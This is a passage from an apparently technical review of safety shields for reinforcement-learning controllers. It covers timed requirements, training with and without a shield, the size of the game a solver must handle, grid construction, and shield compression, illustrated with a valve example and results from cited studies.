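Minimising interventions raised the cost by 3.7% compared with random choice, while the rule with the lowest cost needed 29% more interventions. By the paper's figures, following the controller's own preference raised the cost by 1.1% compared with random choice, although the paper prints this as a 1.1% improvement. Alshiekh and colleagues had proposed letting the controller rank its commands, but that kind of information didn't help in this test.

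One likely reason is that the first premise also fails. A controller trained without a shield rates each command as if it will make all later choices itself. For the valve with R1 and R2, suppose each opening loses 10 points for wear and each second of inflow earns 1. Six seconds into an alarm, the controller opens the valve, planning to keep it open for 20 seconds for a net gain of 10 points. A least-interfering shield passes the command because the last safe opening comes at 7 seconds. If the alarm stays on, the shield closes the valve at 10 seconds, after only 4 seconds of inflow, for a net loss of 6 points. Blocking the opening would have avoided this loss, although safety didn't require it.

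Anand and colleagues distinguish two meanings of minimal interference. One is changing the probability of each course of events as little as possible, and the other is minimizing the expected number of choices that differ from the best ones. Neither measures the task's reward, but minimal interference is a sensible default when the shield's designer doesn't know that reward, as with the hot-water tank whose energy use nobody could predict. A designer who knows the reward can do better by using it to choose replacement actions, and better still by letting the controller learn with the shield in place.

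### Training behind the shield

In principle, training behind a shield should never lead to a worse result than adding the same shield afterwards. A controller trained behind the shield could do anything a controller and a post-shield do together by choosing the replacement actions itself, provided it observes what the shield observes, such as how long the valve has been open. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a related result for limits on the probability of a violation. The best policy within its shield achieves nearly the highest reward possible under the limit, and the gap narrows as the shield's bounds on the risk become more accurate. But training doesn't always find the best policy, so comparing the two approaches also requires experiments.

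Alshiekh and colleagues compared learning with and without shields in five simulated settings. Three of them have timing limits: how long an agent may stay on a bomb, how long a submarine's oxygen lasts, and how long a water tank's valve must hold its setting (at least three steps).

| Task | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robot in a 9 × 9 grid | no crashes; at most two consecutive steps on a bomb | the shielded robot learned faster; large penalties without a shield kept the reward below the maximum |
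| Robot in a 15 × 9 grid | no crashes into walls or a moving opponent | only a robot that ranked three commands, without penalties for corrections, found the best path |
| Car driving around a block | no crashes into walls | the shielded car learned faster and never crashed; the unshielded one still crashed at the end |
| Submarine video game | surface before the oxygen runs out; don't surface too early without divers | same score with and without a shield, but no violations with it |
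| Hot-water tank | no overflow or dry tank; each valve setting lasts three steps | both reached an optimal policy, the shielded controllers much sooner |

For the tank, enforcing a minimum time shortened training and did not reduce the long-run reward. The grid results also indicate that ranking can help during training because, when a shield rejects three ranked commands and chooses a fourth, the robot can learn about all four in one step.

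Brorholt and colleagues tested five other simulated systems, including a car, an electrical converter and an oil pump that has to stay off for at least two seconds after each shutdown. They repeated each training ten times and evaluated each controller in 1,000 runs. Controllers trained with the shield performed better than those given it only after training. On the cruise-control task in the earlier table, the difference was 36% even against the replacement rule with the lowest cost. Unshielded controllers with small penalties had the lowest costs of all, but part of that advantage came from violating the requirements.

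Two newer studies also support training with a shield, although neither enforces a timed requirement. In one grid world from *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robot must reach a goal while an adversary tries to catch it. The shielded robot learned this quickly. The unshielded robot never learned to avoid being caught, and its reward stayed low throughout training. In another grid, with slippery ground next to lava, the unshielded robot learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava.

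The controllers in *Learning When to Act* (2026) choose both a command and the time until the next one. Longer intervals are better because they require less communication. Removing the shield and its training penalty shortened the average interval from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for a pendulum and from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds for a cart with a pole. The test removed both at once, so it doesn't separate their effects. When the interval was fixed and the pendulum's controller chose only the command, the shield intervened on 80.6% of steps.

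The platoon controllers are the exception, earning 22% to 44% less reward when they trained with the shield than when it was added afterwards. Bloem and colleagues write that more experiments are needed to explain this. One possible cause is that they used a basic timed post-shield, which may keep control after an error. The learner's commands then no longer affect the cars, and it learns from the shield's driving instead of its own. A pre-shield avoids this problem because the controller itself chooses every command that the machine carries out. The clearest gains in the other studies also came from pre-shields. On this evidence, a pre-shield during training is the better choice where engineers can modify the training program.

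### How clocks and constants enlarge the game

Before the shield can run, software has to solve its game. For timed requirements, the difficulty depends mainly on the number of clocks and the size of the constants.

The clock x in R1 has a limit of 3 seconds. The automaton compares x only with whole numbers up to 3, so a solver needs to distinguish just eight cases: the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, the three intervals between them, and everything above 3. If the largest constant a clock is compared with is k, there are 2k + 2 cases, or 22 for the 10-second limit in R2.

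The two clocks give 8 × 22 = 176 combinations, but some of these need further division. For example, when x is between 2 and 3 and y is between 9 and 10, the valve may close before the deadline if x reaches 3 before y reaches 10. Otherwise R1 and R2 conflict. Each of the 30 combinations in which both clocks are between whole numbers therefore splits into three, depending on whether x reaches its next whole number first, y does, or both do together. This brings the total to 236 for each location of the automaton.

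| Game | Cases per location |
|---|---|
| R1 alone | 8 |
| R2 alone | 22 |
| R1 and R2 | 236 |
| R1 and R2 with a second copy of each clock | about 181,000 |
| R1 and R2, with 3.001 seconds instead of 3 | about 180 million |

The fourth row matters for the timed post-shield because its two monitors each have their own clocks. The pre-shield has only one monitor, so its game is much smaller. Fault models for recovery add more clocks.

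The last row shows the effect of precision. With limits of 3 and 10 seconds, the solver can count in seconds. With a limit of 3.001 seconds, it must count in milliseconds, so the constants become 3,001 and 10,000. Rounding the minimum time up to 3.1 seconds would reduce the total to about 19,000 cases and keep the shield safe, but the valve would stay open a tenth of a second longer.

Solvers that use zones rarely check these cases one by one, and the valve game's solution has the same four rows whatever the limits are. Zones help less when many clocks interact.

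### Grids for physical motion

Brorholt and colleagues' method for building grid shields runs nᵏ simulations per cell for every command, where k is the number of dimensions and n is the number of sample points in each. Among their examples, the oil pump had the most dimensions and took the longest. A coarse grid of 280,000 cells took 3 minutes, but the shield was useless because it classified even the starting state as unsafe. A finer grid of 1.1 million cells gave a working shield after 32 minutes with two sample points per dimension, and took 5 hours and 23 minutes with four.

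Replacing samples with calculated bounds restores the proof but takes far longer. For a ball that a player has to keep bouncing, sampling took 19 minutes on a grid of 3.6 million cells. JuliaReach, a program that calculates every state the ball could reach, took 41 hours, about 130 times as long. Two days of computing is probably practical for a team that builds one shield for a machine in long service, but it is too slow for a team that changes the model every day.

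### Compressing a shield

A finished shield must also fit into the machine's computer. *Uppaal Coshy* presents a method for compressing a shield without changing which commands it allows. Neighbouring cells often allow the same commands, so the program merges them into larger rectangular blocks:

1. At first, every cell is a block of its own.
2. The program picks a block and tries to extend it in one dimension at a time.
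3. It accepts an extension only if all cells in the larger block allow the same commands, the block doesn't overlap a finished one, and whatever remains of a partly covered neighbour is still a rectangle.
4. When the block can't grow any further, the program moves on to the next.

It then stores the result as a decision tree, which finds the right block through a series of comparisons such as "is the speed below 3?"

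| Model | Time to compute the shield | Cells | Time to compress | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 218 s | 1,430,000 | 53 s | 2,972 |
| Electrical converter | 1,430 s | 136,800 | 21 s | 571 |
| Random walk | 82 s | 40,000 | 1.5 s | 60 |
| Water tank | 0.1 s | 168 | 0.1 s | 24 |

The ball's shield shrinks by a factor of about 480. Its model is easy to compress because half of the cells represent a ball that has stopped, which no command can save. The converter's model lacks that advantage, but its shield still shrinks by a factor of 240. The method doesn't always find the smallest number of blocks because it never undoes an earlier choice.

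The number of cells also doesn't predict the computing time. The converter has a tenth as many cells as the ball but took more than six times as long. Its behaviour is more random, so the program ran 20 simulations from each sample point instead of one.

Compression saves memory but not computing time, because the program must first compute the whole grid. Choosing better quantities for the grid can save both. For the ball, the team replaced height p with energy, 9.81p + v²/2, where v is the speed. Energy stays constant while the ball is in the air, so a much coarser grid is precise enough. The new grid has 1,300 cells, the shield took 5 seconds to compute, and compression reduced it to 79 blocks. This approach requires knowing the physics well enough to find such a quantity, and many machines may not have one.
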